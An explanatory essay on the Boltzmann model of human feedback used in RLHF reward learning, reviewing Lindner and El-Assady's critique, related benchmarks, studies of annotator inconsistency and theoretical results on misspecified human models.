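# "Humans are not Boltzmann distributions": the limits of standard models of human feedback

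## What is the Boltzmann model of human feedback, and why is it the default?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on human judgments. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. A designer can write one for a video game by using the game's own score, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful chatbot answer. In RLHF, developers instead show people examples of the system's behaviour, ask which they prefer, infer a reward function from the replies, and train the system to score well on it.

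The inference step, reward learning, depends on a human model, an assumed rule linking what people value to the feedback they give. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, also called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. Under this model, people tend to pick the better option but err at random, and they err less often as the difference in value between the options grows. Lindner and El-Assady dispute this model in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), but it remains the default.

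### From a choice to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that it is worth checking recent sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer (A) to the Zuma answer (B).

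That preference is all the training data contains. It doesn't show how much better A is, and it might be a mistake. Suppose 100 annotators (the people who compare or rate outputs to produce training data) see the same pair, and 73 choose A. If the developers assume that annotators never make mistakes, each choice for A means that A's reward is at least as high as B's, and each choice for B means the reverse. Only equal rewards fit all 100 choices, and equal rewards ignore the majority's preference. To learn from a split vote, the developers need a human model that allows for mistakes.

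The Boltzmann model supplies one. For an option c with value u(c), the probability that a person chooses c is

P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′))

where the sum runs over every option on offer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In short, P(c) is proportional to exp(β·u(c)). The name comes from physics, where the same form gives the chance of finding a system in a state of a given energy. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss between equals, and as β grows very large the person almost always picks the best.

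With two answers, the value of each is its reward r, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

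If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time. A careless annotator with β = 0.2 chooses A 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and a very reliable one with β = 5 chooses A 99.3% of the time.

Reward learning uses the model in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A and developers assume β = 1, the reward gap that best fits those choices is ln(73/27), or about 1. At β = 5 the same votes imply a gap of 0.2, and at β = 0.2 a gap of 5. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the gap, so strong preferences among careless people can produce the same votes as weak preferences among careful ones.

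Separating the two requires a case where the reward is already known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used a calibration phase in which they gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback according to it, and fitted β to the results. They note that most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a convenient value. The choice of β hardly matters for ranking the two answers about South Africa, since β only stretches or shrinks the reward scale. It matters when developers pool feedback from people, or from kinds of feedback, with different error rates.

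### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Comparisons are the obvious case of choosing between options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that much other feedback fits the same formula. To apply it, one must specify the set of options the person was choosing from, even if nobody laid those options out, and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of the feedback then follows from the rewards of those behaviours.

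| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or leave it alone | Staying put from then on, or carrying on |
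| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world in which a rug lies between a robot and its goal. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and prefers the one around the rug, the robot learns that the rug is bad to walk on but learns nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a route around the rug, the robot also learns that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

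A shared formula also lets a system combine evidence by multiplying the probabilities of each piece of feedback, provided the pieces are independent given the reward. The weak point is that the system can't see what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess about those options can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

### Where the model sits in RLHF today

In standard RLHF the formula enters when developers train the reward model, the network that stands in for the reward function. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. For each pair of answers, training then minimises

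loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the S-shaped logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, with β set to 1. Suppose an annotator chose A. If the reward model already scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores apart in A's favour. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the canonical reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for preference data. It is in commercial use too: *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward models whose scores guide the training of chat models in production.

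Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but keeps the formula. As Liu and colleagues set out the derivation, it starts from the last stage of RLHF, where the chatbot learns to earn high reward while a penalty of weight τ holds it close to its starting version. The best chatbot under that objective has an exact description. Its probability of giving an answer is the starting version's probability times exp(r/τ), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Turned around, this makes the reward of an answer equal to τ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the common term cancels. Developers can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the loss and train directly on the annotators' choices. (DPO papers usually write this penalty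 weight as β. It is a different quantity from the rationality parameter.)

The choices can also come from a language model instead of people. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs, with a frontier language model as the judge. It also lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models whose training included DPO. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b scored several candidate answers to each prompt, and the developers took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar set-up with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge. It used no human preference labels because the developers lacked the resources.

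These projects use the same loss, but the probability inside it now describes the AI judge's mistakes rather than a person's, plus the effect of whatever rules the developers used to pick the pairs. Those rules can differ a lot. The LLM-jp-4 team dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, while the Cantonese team required the chosen answer to be the longer one. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question how well the AI judge matches human judgment and how its biases affect what the system learns.

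Some training uses no model of human feedback. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and that check can serve as the reward. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to RLHF, since no such program can check whether an answer is helpful, safe or well phrased.

### What the model assumes

Anyone who fits the standard formula to a pool of annotators' choices takes on four assumptions.

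- There is one fixed reward function. Everyone shares it and it stays the same throughout. The 27 annotators who chose the Zuma answer must have slipped; they cannot simply have wanted a short reply. The gaps must also add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats some third answer by 1, then A must beat the third by 2, and 88% of annotators should choose it.
- There is one β for everyone. A specialist in South African politics and a tired novice are equally reliable, on every prompt. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that in practice β is typically a fixed constant, which implies uniform reliability.
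- Errors depend only on the reward gap. Two comparisons with the same gap produce the same share of errors, even if one takes a glance and the other an hour of fact-checking.
- Other options have no effect on a comparison. In the general formula, the odds of A against B are exp(β(r(A) − r(B))), whatever else is on offer.

The last of these has odd consequences when options resemble each other. Suppose β = 1, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and the developers add an answer C that is A with a comma moved, with the same reward as A. Under the Boltzmann model, A and C get 42% each and B falls from 27% to 16%, though one might expect A and C to split A's old share and B to keep its own.

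The first assumption is hard to check because different groups can produce similar tallies. One hundred people who each choose A with probability 73% produce about the same tally as 73 people who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B. The model fits the same reward gap to both groups, even though nobody in the second group has made a mistake. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO and its relatives change the optimization method but keep the single shared reward.

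Real annotators break these assumptions, but the assumptions are very useful. If errors are random around one shared reward, more data removes their effect. With 100 annotators split 73 to 27, the standard error on the fitted gap is about 0.23, and with 10,000 split in the same proportion, it is about 0.02. Developers would then only need to collect enough comparisons, without knowing why anyone erred.

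### Why researchers use it

The model descends from work on choice by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed as an axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that people choose options with probability proportional to their weights. Writing each weight as the exponential of a score gives the Boltzmann form. This adds no assumption, since any positive number is the exponential of some score. Reward learning does add one, which is that the score is the person's reward multiplied by β.

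The Boltzmann model can also be derived from noisy perception, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes. Suppose a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. Other error distributions give other models, such as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses normally distributed errors.

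Jeon and colleagues give a more general defence, based on the principle of maximum entropy. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough, and so fall short of the best achievable reward by some average amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall. Under the principle, a modeller who knows nothing else about the person should choose the most spread-out pattern, because any other would assume extra information. That pattern is the Boltzmann distribution, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. If two answers are worth 1 and 0, a β of 1 means an average shortfall of 0.27, and a β of 5 means 0.007.

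The maximum-entropy argument is about what to assume when we lack information, and it supports less of current practice than it may seem to. With only two options, the average shortfall already determines the probability of each choice, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. Reward models also use the same β for every pair of answers, and the derivation gives no reason to do so.

The remaining reason is convenience. The Boltzmann model has a closed formula for the probabilities and for their gradients, the slopes that training follows. Fitting a reward model becomes logistic regression, a familiar statistical procedure, and the loss takes one line of code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes the model's usefulness to its simple loss and accepts that preferences also vary in ways the model leaves out. Lindner and El-Assady write that simple human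 models are used mainly because they make learning more tractable, and they expect more realistic models to make it harder.

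## What do Lindner and El-Assady argue?

Lindner and El-Assady wrote *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* for a workshop on communication in human-AI interaction at IJCAI-ECAI 2022, an international AI conference. It is a short position paper with no experiment or formal model. They argue that researchers who train AI systems on human input need more realistic models of the people who provide it, to both design and test algorithms.

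Lindner and El-Assady sort the interaction between people and AI systems into three kinds. In instruction, a person tells the system what to do, for example by demonstrating a task or pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. In evaluation, the person tells the system how well it is doing, by comparing two attempts, as in RLHF, or by switching it off. In cooperation, the two work on a shared problem and learn from each other, as when a worker and a robot assemble a product. The paper deals mainly with instruction and evaluation, which they think raise most of the same problems as cooperation in a more concrete form.

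Lindner and El-Assady object that researchers model people as perfectly rational or, failing that, as noisy but unbiased. Unbiased means that the errors have no consistent direction. They write that this picture "is, of course, wrong", treating that as obvious and citing nothing for it.

### The B-Pref benchmark

The most realistic attempt they discuss in any detail is *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from comparisons. It replaces human annotators with simulated teachers, because testing every algorithm on real people would take too long and researchers can't observe a real person's reward function. The teachers compare short clips of simulated robots that walk, press a button or sweep an object into place. Their preferences come from a known reward function, so researchers can check how much of that reward the robot ends up earning.

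One teacher always prefers the better clip. The others each depart from it in one way:

- The noisy teacher follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1.
- The mistaken teacher picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is.
- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step further back counts 10% less, so a reward ten steps before the end has about a third of its normal weight.
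- The remaining two teachers skip a comparison when neither clip shows much good behaviour, or call a tie when the clips are close.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms. Both learned fairly well from teachers who gave only correct labels, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Skips and ties did not cause this problem, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot they were more useful than a perfect label for every pair.

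Lindner and El-Assady call B-Pref a promising step, but object that it doesn't draw its irrationalities from research on cognitive biases or data on real people. The objection is fair, and Lee and colleagues admit that their teachers may not match real behaviour exactly. Lindner and El-Assady also credit the benchmark with modelling systematic mistakes. This is generous, because the mistaken teacher errs at random and only the short-sighted one consistently errs in one direction.

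### Three demands and 18 questions

In place of the noisy but unbiased person, Lindner and El-Assady want human models that are personal, contextual and dynamic.

Lindner and El-Assady call for personal models because they see no hope of a universal one. They think a user's conscientiousness probably affects how the user evaluates a system. Prior knowledge matters too, since an expert may be able to give a near-perfect demonstration of a task that a novice can't demonstrate but may still judge competently with the right interface. If so, even a separate β (the model's rationality parameter) for each person isn't enough, because the same novice is more reliable when judging than when demonstrating.

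A contextual model would account for where and when the interaction happens and which social and cultural norms apply. Lindner and El-Assady give the example of a medical doctor, who might assess information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a smartphone assistant. The doctor and the phone user differ in training as well as in what is at stake, so comparing the same doctor at work and at home would better isolate the effect of context.

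Third, Lindner and El-Assady call for models of human feedback that change during the interaction, because people learn what a system can do, the system changes, and people's energy and motivation rise and fall. For example, an annotator's two-hundredth comparison of the day may be more careless or better informed than the tenth.

Lindner and El-Assady turn these demands into 18 research questions. For each demand, they ask three questions about people and three about system design. The table paraphrases six of the questions.

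| Demand | A question about people | A question about system design |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Which personality factors can researchers measure that clearly affect feedback? | How far should a system trust an individual user's answers? |
| Contextual | How does context influence personality factors, and can researchers model the two separately? | In which contexts can a system rely on users for good feedback? |
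| Dynamic | Can researchers measure and predict changes during an interaction? | How much can a system learn about a user as it goes, and how much must designers build in? |

The design questions depend on the questions about people. For example, a system can discount a tired user's answers only if someone has found a measurable sign of tiredness. All 18 questions are broad, and the paper proposes no experiments to answer them.

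Lindner and El-Assady concede that the fields they draw on don't have ready answers. Neuroscientists study the basis of human behaviour in detail, but designers can't yet act on their findings. Behavioural and cognitive psychologists ask many similar questions, but often too broadly to guide a model of feedback. Lindner and El-Assady also admit that it is unclear how a system could learn good behaviour from biased feedback about rewards.

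Lindner and El-Assady appeal to cognitive science but don't adopt any of its models or name a theory of choice, memory or attention. They also don't propose an equation to replace the Boltzmann one. Kaufmann and colleagues are more specific in their survey, which lists effects that could distort feedback, such as question wording, query order and fatigue. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering. If so, there may be no stable reward function for the system to recover.

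### Does the error matter?

A false model can still be useful, since a simple model that needs little data may work better in practice than an accurate one that needs a lot. Showing that researchers should replace the Boltzmann model requires evidence that its errors lead to worse systems.

Lindner and El-Assady offer little evidence that current methods suffer heavily when their assumptions about people fail. They cite B-Pref, but its results don't quite show this. Both algorithms tested in B-Pref fitted rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula at β = 1. They often did poorly with the noisy teacher, even though it follows exactly that formula and the human model was therefore correct. They did fairly well with the perfect teacher, which doesn't follow the formula. In these tests, wrong labels caused the poor results, whether or not the human model was correct.

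*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which introduces a rival human model, argues more directly that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do when researchers know the reward, researchers can't use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That is too strong, because a wrong model can still recover the right order of rewards. B-Pref's mistaken teacher violates the Boltzmann model, since its error rate doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap, but it still picks the better clip 90% of the time. With enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted rewards would rank the clips correctly, and only the gaps between them would be wrong.

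Systematic errors are more serious. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues including Lindner, gives an example. An evaluator always recognises that type A actions are worth 1. The evaluator recognises 40% of type B actions as worth 10, but overlooks the value of the other 60% and rates them 0. Even counting those as zeros, B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer that A's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. Collecting more comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

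The case against the standard model therefore depends on whether real annotators make errors of this kind. Lindner and El-Assady presented no evidence in 2022 that they do, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises findings that raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with their own views.

Their argument about testing is stronger. If researchers build the Boltzmann model into an algorithm and then simulate the annotators with the same model, the test can't show what happens when the model is false. More realistic simulated people could show this and, as Lindner and El-Assady point out, would also spare researchers a user study for every small change to an algorithm.

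### What the demands rule out

The title of the paper suggests that the Boltzmann formula has to go, but a Boltzmann model can meet all three demands. Let the reward and β depend on the person h, the context x and the time t:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(h, x, t) · (r(A; h, x, t) − r(B; h, x, t))))

The model keeps its exponential form but is now personal, contextual and dynamic. Lindner described the target of the criticism more exactly in a 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writing that current models usually assume fixed preferences and a constant noise model. The three demands are a much stronger objection to that fixed, unbiased version than to the formula itself.

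The flexible version can fit any pattern of choices. For a single comparison, it can match any choice probability between 0 and 1 by adjusting the reward gap. If the gap can change freely with every person, context and moment, the model makes no predictions. It also can't distinguish a taste from a bias. When someone keeps choosing long answers, the formula fits equally well whether the person values length or is misled by it. Researchers have to decide which factors may vary and how, and the questions about people are meant to gather the information they need to do so.

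One objection does apply to the exponential form itself, which makes odd predictions when two options are nearly identical, but Lindner and El-Assady don't raise it.

### What followed

Other researchers have cited the paper, mostly in passing. Kaufmann and colleagues call the Boltzmann model useful and, in the same sentence, cite the paper among criticisms of it. They then review adaptations, such as a separate β for each annotator. Casper and colleagues cite the paper when they say that most work on RLHF ignores personality and context. They take the criticism further, arguing that the difficulty of representing one person's values with a reward function is a fundamental problem, and they question whether researchers should model preferences with a reward at all. They also warn that modelling human irrationality can make reward learning difficult, so designers must trade efficiency against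 accuracy.

Lindner and El-Assady continued this work most directly with Yannick Metz of the University of Konstanz. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents software for running experiments on human feedback. A participant watches recordings of a simulated agent and can rate them, rank them, correct a move, demonstrate a better attempt or highlight the features that matter. The software logs each action, so researchers can compare kinds of feedback across people and tasks.

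Metz and colleagues list six influences on the quality of feedback. They expect experiments to isolate three of them: the kind of feedback, the task and the stage of training. Personality, knowledge and mental effort are harder to measure because they are tangled up with other influences. The team keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces the constant β with a weighted sum:

β = α(type)·β(type) + α(task)·β(task) + α(progress)·β(progress) + …

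Each α is a weight, and in the simplest case all the weights are equal. The formula lets reliability vary, but because it adds the factors, it can predict reliable answers even when people can only guess. Suppose the kind of feedback and the stage of training each have a β of 3, while the task is so hard that its β is 0, which means guessing. With equal weights the average is 2, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick an answer one point better 88% of the time. Multiplying the factors would avoid this, since the result would be 0.

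Metz and colleagues offer the sum as a simplification and say that estimating each factor separately generally becomes infeasible as the list grows. They also suggest recalibrating during training, by mixing in examples with a known reward or asking about the same example twice. They had not yet run a large user study. A follow-up, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), describes six kinds of feedback using Jeon and colleagues' choice-set scheme, so this line of work has stayed close to the framework that Lindner and El-Assady criticised in 2022.

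Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, took a broader view. They surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions:

- Three concern the person: what the feedback is for, whether the person expresses it explicitly, and whether they volunteer it or answer a query.
- Three concern the interface: whether the feedback is absolute or relative, whether it is about whole examples or single features, and whether it refers to observed or imagined behaviour.
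- Three concern the reward model: how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many answers were possible, and whether the system has other sources of reward.

They also propose seven measures of feedback quality: expressiveness, ease, definiteness (how well the system can gauge the uncertainty in the feedback), context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Precision and unbiasedness bear most on the Boltzmann model, in which lowering β can represent imprecision but not bias. A precise annotator gives the same answer when asked again, so researchers can check precision by repeating a question. To check for bias, they need examples whose reward they already know, which RLHF projects usually lack.

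Together, the two projects take up about eight of the 18 questions. Researchers could use RLHF-Blender to study how personality and prior knowledge affect feedback, which influences on feedback change over time, which kind of feedback suits a user, how far to trust it, and whether explanations improve it. The 2024 framework adds the questions of which parts of the context matter and how a system can fit its queries to the situation. Both projects organise these questions more than they answer them. The demand for dynamic models has had the least attention. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover change over time or fully discuss how people and systems adapt to each other.

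## How do real annotators depart from the model, and what does the error cost?

Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by 1, but annotators overrate B by 1.5 because it is longer. They choose as if A were worse by 0.5, so with β = 1 A wins 38% of the comparisons. Developers who fit the standard model to these votes will infer that A's reward is 0.5 lower than B's. Collecting more labels makes them more confident in this wrong ranking. A majority vote among 101 annotators picks A less than 1% of the time.

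Carelessness alone doesn't reverse the ranking, because a large enough sample of careless but unbiased annotators still puts A ahead. Assuming a different β doesn't correct the length bias either, because it rescales the fitted gap without changing its sign.

The bonus matters most when the answers are close. If A were better by 3, the fitted gap would be 1.5, which is too small but has the right sign.

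### Do annotators have the preferences they report?

The Boltzmann model assumes that people have a preference behind every answer they give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have no such preference, or none that lasts. They studied two datasets. In PRISM, the source of the South African president example, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

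Both rates include differences that make sense. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same answer as well as a similar prompt. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers differently, which may be an ordinary preference. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In an appendix, they use a wider pool of 43,933 pairs and get 54.9%.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of them differ in substance. For example, one prompt is about how a school records grades, while its partner is about pupils' personal details more broadly. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected.

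The other three pairs each word the same request in two ways, so they give a cleaner test. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which someone scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by hand.

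| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

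A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly.

A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. The reply about Kanye West can look balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time.

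These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team looked only at scores that had changed. The sorting also depends on what the researchers think anyone could care about. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Inattention might explain some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

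### Does the inconsistency have a direction?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in people's scores is biased rather than random, so the standard model can't treat it as noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers also report that dropping the less consistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts.

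The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, though the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. An appendix counts 17 flipped prompts, without giving the total, and another 11 when the panels include only the *less* consistent half. The team doesn't report how many prompts would flip if it dropped half the annotators at random, though some surely would.

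The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. For each annotator, the team divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones will have a high ratio and so count as inconsistent.

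A ceiling effect could also make strict annotators look consistent. Suppose two people agree on the order of five dangerous prompts. The lenient one scores them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strict one would score each 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so all five get 100. Both give harmless prompts 0. The strict annotator's ratings don't vary within the dangerous theme, so the ratio is 0, while the lenient annotator's is above 0, even though neither has wavered. Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't remove this effect, and the paper reports no test for it. The claim that inconsistent annotators are biased towards leniency is therefore unproven.

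The team also tried to predict the ratio from annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits, but found almost no relationship. The ratio varied far more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). If the measure were sound, these results would support Lindner and El-Assady's call for contextual models more than their call for personal ones.

### Could a richer noise model absorb all this?

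Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a Bradley–Terry model with extra parameters for each annotator and each item could handle these problems. They accept that such models exist, and that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on that as a weak preference.

They reply that developers should treat each type of answer differently: discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people. Putting every answer on one noise scale hides the difference between an answer that carries no information and one that holds only under a particular wording.

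This is only partly convincing. The Boltzmann model can already represent a non-attitude by setting β to 0 for that person and question. But non-attitudes are hard to recognise, because a person with no opinion still has to click on something. Recognising them requires more data about each annotator, whichever formula developers use.

The paper suggests that developers could repeat questions later, reword them, swap the order of the two answers, or check whether someone takes a coherent position across related items. The team estimates that repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

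Repeats would not catch a consistent bias, such as the length bias in the opening example or an annotator's habit of reading "helpful" as "informative" when the developers meant something else. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Their evidence also concerns ratings, whereas RLHF usually relies on choices between two answers. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose A over B and still give B the higher rating. Conversely, someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day would look inconsistent in this study but could still make the same choices. The team also didn't train any reward models, so we don't yet know whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one.

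### What does a wrong human model cost?

Lambert's textbook describes the Bradley–Terry model as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, so it isn't obvious how much its errors matter. Most of the theory concerns robots that learn from demonstrations rather than from comparisons.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct human model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. When actions are continuous, like the pressure on a throttle, for any set of demonstrations there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

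Even a small discrepancy between the model and the person can mislead the robot if it lies exactly where the data are. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and really prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a sliver of the range next to 1. The sliver is so thin that the bias barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the robot's only observation falls inside it, the robot infers that the person likes high numbers. They think this is unlikely in practice, since the bias has to coincide with the observed actions.

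They also proved a more hopeful result, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Take one action and plot the logarithm of its probability as the reward parameter changes. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. It can then have only one peak, so an action that has started to become less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla: raising the value of chocolate should never make that person switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

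expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × mismatch

The mismatch is the average KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving the mismatch halves the bound.

The condition can fail even in a three-by-three grid, if moving up is best at low and high values of the parameter but not in between. The bound on the mismatch can also be very loose. For people with false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, it includes the factor 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. In the paper's grid experiments, γ is 0.98, so the factor is 2,500.

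Getting the mismatch small enough is still worthwhile, but the bound doesn't guarantee the right ranking. The length example satisfies log-concavity if rewards stay within a limited range, yet the worse answer still ranks first. Its squared error is 2.25, which is within the bound because the mismatch is large.

Hong and colleagues tested the hopeful result on people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a program to imitate the pooled play of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's location from people's play. Its human model was at first a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the imitation. The error in the inferred location fell as the model improved, with no sign of a small mismatch in the model causing a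 very large error.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers adjusted the model directly towards the behaviour it was meant to match. Designers who don't know that behaviour may improve a model in one respect and leave it wrong in another.

### When the standard assumption is worse than nothing

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found much greater harm from the error. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how much probability a robot gave to the true reward after watching them. When the robot wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

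For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. The Boltzmann robot assumes the person saw both and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

The wrong assumption about irrationality did more damage than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even helped. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the robot learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and a robot that modeled their short-sightedness could remove about half of its uncertainty. In many cases, a robot with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one using the Boltzmann model.

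All these people were simulated, and in the small random worlds the Boltzmann robot always used β = 10, which makes it very confident. A robot with β = 0 ignores behaviour and keeps its initial guess. Designers who fit β to people with known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did, should therefore be able to avoid doing worse than the initial guess on average, though they would still learn less than with the right model.

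### Which errors are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors matter when a robot has unlimited demonstrations. If people take the best action most often in every situation, and every other action at least occasionally, a robot that assumes the Boltzmann model will still learn a reward with the right best policy (the rule for what to do in each situation), even if people's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

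Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder, because the robot can be wrong only about β, and the true β must be the same in every situation. If the robot is wrong about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, it loses even the guarantee about the best policy. Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct discount rate would give a similar policy, but they didn't prove it in that paper.

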